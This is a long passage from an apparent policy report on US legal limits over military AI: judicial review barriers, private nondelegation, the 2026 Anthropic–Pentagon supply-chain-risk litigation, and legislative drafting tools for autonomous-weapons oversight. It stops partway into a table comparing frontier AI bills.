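Many suits against agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress kept much of the military's work out of it. Military functions are exempt from the act's requirements for formal hearings and public comment. Congress also excluded "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from the whole act, including its provisions on judicial review. An officer who chooses targets with Maven during a war would almost certainly fall under this exclusion, though lawyers could argue over whether an undeclared war counts. A Pentagon policy written in Washington is easier to challenge, but the act also bars review of decisions that Congress has "committed to agency discretion".

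The Administrative Procedure Act bars judicial review of decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", which includes decisions under statutes so open that a judge has no standard to apply. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA dismissed a technician after he told the agency that he was gay. Congress had let the director dismiss any employee whenever he should "deem" it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review the dismissal under the act, because the statute relied on the director's own judgment, but it let the technician pursue his constitutional claims. The Defense Department's power to fund research "of potential interest" to it raises the same problem. In ordinary fields the Court applies this exception sparingly, so a word like "appropriate" does not always prevent review.

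Judges also defer to the executive on security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not overrule the Navy's judgment, because predicting whether someone will betray secrets is a job for the agency. It added that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Government lawyers cite the case well beyond clearances, and they would surely cite it if a company challenged a finding that its model was unsafe for classified work. But that exception leaves Congress free to provide for review.

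Spending decisions are also hard to challenge in court. Congress often gives an agency one large sum for a broad purpose. The Indian Health Service used part of such a sum to treat children with disabilities in the Southwest, then ended the program to spend the money elsewhere. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review that choice, as long as the money went to purposes the statute permitted. It also confirmed that committee reports do not legally bind an agency. Courts would therefore reject a claim that the Pentagon should have spent Replicator's first $500 million on testers instead.

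Finally, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer who wanted the CIA to publish its spending lost because every citizen shared his complaint. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenging a surveillance law lost by five votes to four because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to. The program's secrecy kept them from finding out. The people most clearly injured by a targeting error are usually foreigners abroad. After American missiles destroyed a Sudanese drug factory in 1998, its owners sued, saying the United States had wrongly linked them to terrorism. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the justification for the attack a political question, which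 courts do not answer.

Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to get the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which arose from the crash of a bomber testing secret equipment, the Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report from the widows of three civilians who died, without any judge reading it first. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures, and critics say it contained nothing that needed protecting. The government could withhold a targeting model's logs at least as easily.

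### What courts still enforce

Despite these barriers, judges will enforce a clear statutory limit on the military, even in war. During an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress allowed the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, and the Navy ordered its captains to stop ships coming from them as well. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made a captain pay damages for following that order. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court stopped the military's trials of terrorism suspects because they departed from procedures that Congress had set. Within four months, Congress authorized new trials, so legislators ultimately decided whether to allow them.

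Companies can also challenge how the department buys things, and they have the money and motive to do so. In 2016 the data company Palantir, which later built the Maven Smart System, sued the Army over a planned contract for intelligence software. Congress had required agencies to find out whether a commercial product would meet their needs before paying someone to develop a new one. The Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not done this properly and blocked the award until it did. An appeals court agreed in 2018. Anthropic also took its dispute with the Pentagon to court in 2026.

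Other transactions are harder to challenge than ordinary contracts. GAO, which decides contract disputes, generally reviews only whether the agency had the power to use this type of agreement. In 2018, Oracle successfully challenged a production deal for cloud computing that was first valued at up to $950 million. GAO found that the Army could not skip competition, because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was unfinished. Judges have disagreed about when the Court of Federal Claims can hear challenges to these agreements.

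Procurement suits limit how the department uses its powers, but they protect bidders. A company that loses a contract can sue, and it might win by showing that the department ignored a cheaper product, but it has no reason to sue over the winning product misidentifying trucks. The older cases are more useful for safety because Congress had written something definite for a court to enforce, such as a ban on ships sailing to a particular port. A court would have little to enforce in a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment."

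### Resting a decision on a contractor's system

Private companies build most of the AI that the military uses, which raises the question of whether the government can let a company's system make its decisions. The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private party official power without supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, in agreement with miners, set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, the Court approved a revised scheme in which coal companies only proposed prices and a federal commission could accept, reject or change them.

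The Court applied the same rule to the phone subsidies in 2025. A private company estimates the fund's costs, but the FCC reviews the figures and sets the rate. The challengers objected that the FCC almost always accepts the estimates. Kagan replied that what matters is that a recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She noted that rejections might be rare for innocent reasons, such as earlier discussions between the FCC and the company or the company's narrow task.

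This rule is a weak safeguard, because an officer who approves every target that a contractor's software recommends satisfies the doctrine, even if the approvals take seconds. Kagan's innocent explanations are plausible when officials have at least two weeks to review quarterly accounts after the company publishes them, but much less so when targets arrive every minute. The doctrine may not apply to targeting, since soldiers operate the software and the contractor's staff usually do not choose what to attack. It would matter more if the department paid a company to run a system that made decisions about people, such as who loses a clearance.

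Lower courts disagree about how much supervision is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a dispute over a private body that enforces safety and doping rules in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit found the arrangement unconstitutional because the body could investigate, fine and sue without first asking the Federal Trade Commission, which could only reverse a penalty afterwards. The Sixth Circuit thought later review was enough, partly because the commission could write rules to restrain the body. By September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in. If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, an agency would find it harder to defend letting a contractor's system act first and checking the results later. Justice Jackson, however, doubts that the private nondelegation doctrine has any basis in the Constitution.

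### Would a stricter test help?

Defenders of broad delegation argue that courts already have adequate means to limit it. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the end of *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine had eased many of the worries about sweeping grants of power. He added that voters can hold the president responsible for what executive departments do. Kagan argued that because technology changes, requiring exact limits would force Congress either to fix a program in its current form or to write meaningless limits. She noted that under the challengers' theory, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be valid because it contained a number.

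Gorsuch thought even that absurd law would have some value, because every member of Congress would have to explain a vote for a $5 trillion tax. He also argued that judges can refuse to read a vast power into vague words, but when Congress clearly grants one, they can stop it only by striking the law down. Rules that officials make alone also change whenever the administration does, which is hard on the people who live under them. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* adds that no precedent stops the Court from striking down another statute.

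Both sides have a fair point about civilian AI. If Congress let an agency license AI models "in the public interest" without further guidance, a stricter test would force members to decide which models were too dangerous to sell. Kagan's test might do the same if the rest of the statute did not clarify the phrase. The choice of test matters much less for military AI, because Gorsuch's approach allows broad grants where the president already has constitutional authority and is aimed at laws that govern private citizens. Neither test would require Congress to set a definite limit on military AI, such as a ban on weapons that select human targets without approval, but Congress could still vote for one, and courts could then enforce it.

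## What happened when the Pentagon used broad powers against an AI company?

No statute bars the Pentagon from using fully autonomous weapons, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose such a limit by contract. It refused to allow the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by invoking two procurement statutes meant to prevent sabotage and threatening to use a third law, from the Korean War era. Federal judges have since disagreed about whether it was entitled to do so.

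### A limit written into a contract

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. By January 2026, the terms governing the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always included two prohibitions. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

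At first the department showed no concern about the terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. During talks that fall about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

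On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the request general policy. In his AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He did not need a new statute because Congress leaves most contract terms to the department.

The department's position is that elected officials and the law, not suppliers, decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", and that the military's future was not for "unelected tech executives" to determine. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also objected that commanders under attack could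 have to wait for a supplier to answer the phone. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can often buy Americans' location records from a data broker without a warrant, and a model could turn millions of them into profiles that human analysts would not have time to compile.

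These positions overlap more than they appeared to in public. A lawful use can still be one that a model can't perform safely, and a promise to follow the law adds no limits beyond the law, which has few rules on autonomous weapons. If the department did not want either use, accepting the terms would have changed little in practice. But it would have conceded that suppliers may set limits, and the next supplier's limits might be worse.

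### Ten days in February and March

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage.

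The two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using and the second that it was too important to lose. Some senators called this position "incoherent and extreme", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments like the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the designation and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

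Officials wrote the justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated March 2, which is the only analysis behind the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

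### The powers and their conditions

| Source of power | Operative words | Conditions | What the department did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of title 10 | The danger of an "adversary" trying to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Consultation, written findings, and a notice to Congress that discusses milder measures | Used it, with a bare statement that milder measures were unavailable |
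| Section 4713 of title 41 | The risk of acts that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product | Written findings, notice to Congress, and normally a chance for the company to respond first | Used it, and acted at once on grounds of urgency |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Mainly the president's own judgment | Threatened it |
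| No statute | Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None | Announced it, then conceded in court that no statute allowed it |

Both procurement statutes end their lists of dangers with a catch-all, "otherwise subvert" in one and "otherwise manipulate" in the other. Congress passed the first in 2010, fearing attacks through a globalized supply of computer parts, and the second in 2018. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either before this dispute was in September 2025.

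The Defense Production Act has the loosest wording of the three. It lets the president make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work, but it is unclear whether that power includes forcing a company to drop its terms of use. A judge would have little basis for reviewing what a president "deems" necessary, as in the case of the dismissed CIA technician.

Congress wrote more definite conditions into section 3252. The Secretary must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must then send the relevant committees a discussion of the measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth made the finding and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but the letters omitted the discussion. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael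 supplied it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

The committees therefore learned of the formal decision almost at once, much sooner than Congress receives most of the reports it orders. But the letters lacked the one part that would have helped members judge whether the decision made sense, and Congress did not ask for more.

Section 4713 gives companies more protection on paper, since they can normally respond to the case against them before an agency acts, but it has an exception for urgent security needs. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive the determination under this section, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it sued.

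### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9. One went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where companies must file complaints under section 4713 within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other, which challenged section 3252 and the two social media orders, went to a district court in San Francisco.

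District Judge Rita Lin acted first, temporarily blocking the section 3252 designation and both orders on March 26. She rejected "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

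On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

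On August 27 Lin made her ruling final. Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto," which met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because she read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. She also found that the department had broken the required procedure by not discussing milder measures and by using an assessment from the wrong official. The department replied that these errors were harmless, but she thought fuller information might have changed the outcome.

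Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. In March Michael had told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and a week later Michael no longer claimed that it could. The department then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the department tests every new version and decides when to install it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

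Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Government lawyers had argued that the government would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and raised the risk only after the dispute became public. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

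On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also accepted that urgent security needs allowed the department to act immediately. Lin had found no urgency, though she was judging the other designation.

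The case depended largely on the meaning of the catch-all "otherwise manipulate". The judges disagreed about it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic. The majority used a neutral dictionary meaning of "manipulate", to arrange, operate or control skillfully, so the company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable is automatically a risk.

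Henderson's reading is more natural under the rule that judges applied to the eviction ban, because "sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before the general phrase. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since "extract data" is on the same list and does not imply malice. It also makes practical sense, because soldiers are in equal danger if their software fails, whatever the supplier's motive. But it turns a law against sabotage into a way to settle disputes over contract terms, which Congress probably did not expect in 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

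The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they concern different statutes. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" and gave Lin specific procedures to enforce. The judges also differed in how far they trusted the department. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability was a legitimate worry. But if unpredictability were enough, the department could exclude any AI company, since nobody can fully explain how any large model behaves.

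On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing its reversal of pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force. The 180 days for removing Anthropic's products ran out around September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

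### Putting the policy into every contract

While the cases were under way, the administration turned to ordinary contract powers. NSPM-11, the June 5 memorandum that ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, also requires the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Agencies can do so "for default", which blames the supplier, or "for convenience", which does not. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

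An agency can waive the termination for up to a year but must report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Waiver notices for autonomous weapons go to Congress instead.

NSPM-11 also requires contract terms to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system, switch it off, weaken it or "materially modify" it. This is a sensible answer to the fear in Michael's memo because it applies to every supplier, deals with technical control and does not require the government to label anyone an adversary. If the department had put such a clause in its contracts in 2025, it could have addressed the risk of a mid-operation shutdown without a designation.

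Ending a contract is easier to defend in court than blacklisting a company. Lin's order leaves the department free to end contracts lawfully. But the First Amendment protects contractors, so a company could still sue if it had evidence that an agency ended its contract to punish criticism.

Other suppliers have been more willing. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many vendors to choose from, and OpenAI supported that claim by announcing a deal three days later. According to press reports, the deal included an agreed "safety layer." Amodei called it "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was speaking about a direct competitor. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

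### Can a contract replace a statutory limit?

Anthropic's contract was the first check to have any effect. It led to a serious argument over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in the fall of 2025, before any of the AI reports that Congress ordered in the FY26 act were due. A court acted next, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft limits on both uses on June 10, more than three months after the designation. The draft, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links to the dispute, is not law.

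A developer can be a useful early check because it knows its product's flaws. Amodei told the department in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and few people in Congress could have made that argument in detail. A company as large as Anthropic can also afford to sue. But a contract has serious weaknesses as a limit on the military.

The department can switch to another supplier, as it did within hours. A company's terms of use also do not cover models that the department builds itself or gets from other companies. Because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, it would not have known if officials had broken the terms. The same lack of access helped it win in San Francisco, where it showed that it could not sabotage a deployed model.

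A company can also change its mind about its restrictions. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its own and had billions of dollars at stake. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, another supplier with similar terms has to consider that those terms might get it excluded.

Hegseth's objection about elected government has force here too. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and few people would want a supplier with odder views to decide, for example, that its software may not help shoot down missiles. But the objection is a stronger argument for Congress to set the limits than for having no limits beyond existing law, because a statute would come from elected representatives and bind both the department and every supplier. Neither court was asked to decide whether a language model is fit to control a lethal weapon, and neither did.

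Companies may also become a less useful source of warnings for Congress. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A committee that wants to read what an AI developer told the Pentagon about its model's failures may therefore have to overcome White House objections first.

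## Which ways of drafting keep room to adapt and keep control?

A statute can bind the Pentagon and every supplier, which Anthropic's contract could not. But Congress has to write it before anyone knows what the next models will do. Legislators have faced the same difficulty with surveillance, air pollution, armored vehicles and medical software, and have developed several drafting methods to deal with it.

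### Powers that expire and rules that come up for review

To take back a power it has delegated, Congress normally has to pass a bill that the president can veto. If the power has a sunset, the officials who want to keep it have to find the votes to renew it.

A sunset clause forces Congress to vote again on a power it has delegated, but it doesn't inform members about how that power is being used. The broadly worded Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, and from 2006 the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the provision several times before 2013 while many members did not know about the program. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. The provision expired on June 1, 2015, and the next day a new law revived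 it without bulk collection.

A sunset can also end a useful power by accident. Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal. Troops could hardly give up a drone defense because of a dispute over another part of the bill, so a sunset suits waivers and temporary offices better than whole weapons programs. Congress can also put an end date on limits it imposes on others. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years, after which Congress would have had to decide again.

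Mandatory review is gentler, because the rule stays in force while the agency reconsiders it. The Clean Air Act makes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review its main air quality limits every five years, with advice from outside scientists. The agency revised its soot limits in 1987 and then missed the next deadline. In 1994 a federal judge in Arizona ordered it to finish the review, and stricter limits followed in 1997. The law requires only a review, though, and in December 2020 the EPA completed its reviews of soot and ozone by keeping the existing limits.

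The Pentagon already has a duty of this kind, the yearly review of Directive 3000.09, but it comes from a presidential memorandum that any president can withdraw. If Congress wrote the duty into law, missing a review would violate the statute. But hardly anyone has standing to sue over a late review of weapons policy, so a lawsuit like the American Lung Association's in Arizona couldn't enforce the deadline. Congress would need to attach a consequence, such as suspending new waivers until the review is finished.

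### Notices and withheld money

Section 1061 of the FY26 NDAA requires notice of each waiver of Directive 3000.09. It lets the department report up to 30 days afterwards and does not mention extensions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027 (FY27) includes several stronger notice requirements on other subjects. The Secretary would have to send an assessment at least 120 days before withdrawing troops from a NATO country. The Secretary could hold up an officer's promotion for 30 days, but would need to justify any longer delay to Congress in writing. The committee could easily apply the promotion rule to weapons waivers.

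Since *Chadha*, Congress cannot make a waiver depend on a committee's approval. But it can require the department to give notice and then wait a set time, during which members can question officials or draft a restriction. A 30-day wait would be dangerous for an urgent defense against drones but harmless for a weapon that will take a year to build. The drafter therefore has to sort decisions by urgency, because officials will otherwise describe all of them as urgent.

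Some notice provisions require the Secretary to vouch for the decision. The Senate draft, for example, bars cuts to US forces in Korea until the Secretary certifies that they are in the national interest. Having to sign their name to the decision may make the Secretary more careful. But "in the national interest" is about as open-ended as "appropriate", so a Secretary who wants the cuts can sign the certification.

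Withholding money puts more pressure on the department. The FY26 NDAA held back half of the money for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), software for sharing battlefield data and directing units, until Congress received a report. Members had good reason to ask questions, because a September 2025 internal Army memo reported by Reuters rated an early prototype "very high risk" on the grounds that the Army could not control who saw what. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems.

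A program office that needs the second half of its budget will itself push to get the report finished. It has less reason to push if the program spends slowly, because it may not need the withheld half until late in the year. A thin report can also release the money, unless the statute lists what the report must contain or has GAO check it first. If the money is actually held up, soldiers who had no part in the delay wait longer for better software.

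Holding back money also works only if the money passes through the annual bills. The Pentagon had asked for most of its 2027 drone budget through reconciliation, outside those bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, as summarized in *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending into ordinary annual funding. The committee says this is for stability, but the change would also give members something to withhold next year.

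### Required tests, incident records and minimum standards

Since the 1980s Congress has barred major weapons programs from going beyond low-rate production until the operational testing office has reported on realistic tests. Program managers cannot skip this step by citing urgency, but they can build many weapons while production is still classed as low-rate. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 F-35 fighters, some of them to allies, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

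The F-35's problem would be worse with AI because software has no production rate, and the department can copy a finished model to every unit in an afternoon. A testing law for AI would have to apply before first operational use, whichever purchasing route the department took. Enforcing it would also require testers, and the operational testing office has lost most of its civilian posts.

Testing before use will miss some faults, so Congress can also require a record of what goes wrong afterwards. The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, pays for the system but does not run it.

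That separation would be hard to copy in the military, where the person who reports a bad strike may be admitting to a crime or blaming a commander. User reports may also miss some targeting errors. A pilot usually knows when two planes came too close, but an officer who approves a strike on a mislabeled building may never find out. An incident database for AI would therefore need entries from investigators and the software's own logs as well as from users. Committee staff would need the right to search it to avoid depending on the department's summaries.

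The last tool is a fixed minimum requirement that officials may waive if they justify the waiver to Congress. After a dispute over whether the Army was testing its Bradley armored vehicle honestly, Congress in 1986 required the Defense Department to fire realistic munitions at new combat vehicles and aircraft before full production. The Secretary of Defense may waive the tests, but must certify to Congress before full development of the weapon begins that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". The Secretary must also explain how the department will otherwise judge the weapon's ability to survive.

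Three features of that law would carry over well to AI. The standard is a physical test that either took place or did not, the waiver comes early enough to be debated, and the department must give Congress a substitute for the test along with its reason for the waiver. The waiver clause in Directive 3000.09 has none of these features. A minimum can still be set in the wrong place, as with the 500-user threshold in section 1533, and officials can then comply with the law while the dangerous systems fall outside it.

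### Approving changes in advance

All of these tools have trouble with a product that changes after approval. Medical regulators faced this problem early because companies that sell software for reading scans want to retrain it on new images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it applied that rule to every retraining, companies would either update rarely or face long waits for review.

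In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, including the data, the tests and the score that an update must reach before release;
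- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules on images from two brands of scanner, and its plan covers adding a third. The company collects images from the new brand, retrains the software and runs the agreed tests. If the new version reaches the agreed score, the company releases it and records the result. If it falls short, the company cannot use the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to make the software diagnose pneumonia, because that changes the device's purpose.

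Congress required by statute that the device stay safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to the older product its clearance is based on. The FDA may also require a company to notify it when a device does not work as intended under the plan. Within those limits, the FDA and the company can write rules for each product without returning to Congress.

A similar plan would suit a military model that recognizes vehicles in drone video and needs retraining for each new region. The testing office could approve the data requirements and passing scores once, and the program could then update the model in days. Such a plan would not suit replacing one general-purpose model with another, because nobody can list the changes in advance. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, while in the Pentagon the buyer, the user and most of the testers answer to the same Secretary. A committee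 that borrowed the idea would have to say who approves the plan, and the operational testing office is the obvious choice because its director also reports to Congress.

### The House and Senate texts for fiscal year 2027

Arms Control Today describes the House draft of the FY27 NDAA as sparer on autonomous weapons and more deferential to the Pentagon than the Senate's. The House Armed Services Committee approved its text on June 5, 2026, the day President Trump ordered the Defense Department to revise Directive 3000.09. The Senate committee finished its version on June 10.

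| Subject | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | The Pentagon updates its own directive, taking listed issues into account | Congress writes the review process into law |
| Human judgment | Left to the directive | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Stopping a weapon | Left to the directive | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene or terminate, with fail-safes for manual control |
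| Testing | Left to the directive | Criteria in the statute, with a role for the operational testing office |
| Records | Left to the directive | Target selection data and logic; a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No comparable ban reported | AI may not make a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" |

Under the House approach the department could consider an issue, reject it and still comply, but officials can fix a bad rule in weeks. If Congress makes a mistake in the Senate text, the department may have to live with it until the next NDAA or longer, as the Navy did for almost five years with the statute on its lead buyer of autonomous technology.

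The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which seems to let the department decide what is appropriate, but the duties listed after it are easier to check. An auditor can find out whether a weapon records why it chose a target, and GAO would need those records to compare a system's errors in combat with its test results. Putting the senior reviews in the statute would also prevent the department from dropping them by memo.

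The Senate requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene may be hard to meet, because one of the main reasons to build autonomous drones is that an enemy can jam the link to the operator. A strict reading could rule out drones designed to work without a link, while a loose one might accept a drone that breaks off when its time runs out, as Directive 3000.09 already requires. The department would choose between these readings, and courts are unlikely to review its choice, so the committee would do better to settle the question in the text.

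Of these rules, only the nuclear provision leaves almost no room to adapt, which is sensible because no plausible improvement in AI would make a waiver worth the risk. But it covers only the decision to launch and leaves out AI that picks nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. An AI system that wrongly warned a president of incoming missiles might also do as much harm as one that launched a missile.

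The committee's draft supports rapid military use of AI. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and orders a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "at scale and speed". It would also make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress adds the duty and accepts the cut, the office will be unable to do most of the required testing.

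Neither text was law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill, H.R. 8800, but no compromise with the Senate. If the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends on January 3, both bills lapse and the committees start again.

Starting over might help the Senate approach. Most of its language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are enough to write the next NDAA but fall 31 and 11 votes short of overriding a veto.

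### Three bills on frontier AI developers

Congress is also deciding how much power to give a civilian regulator over the companies that build the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

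| Bill | What Congress would fix | What it would leave to the regulator | Who examines the models |
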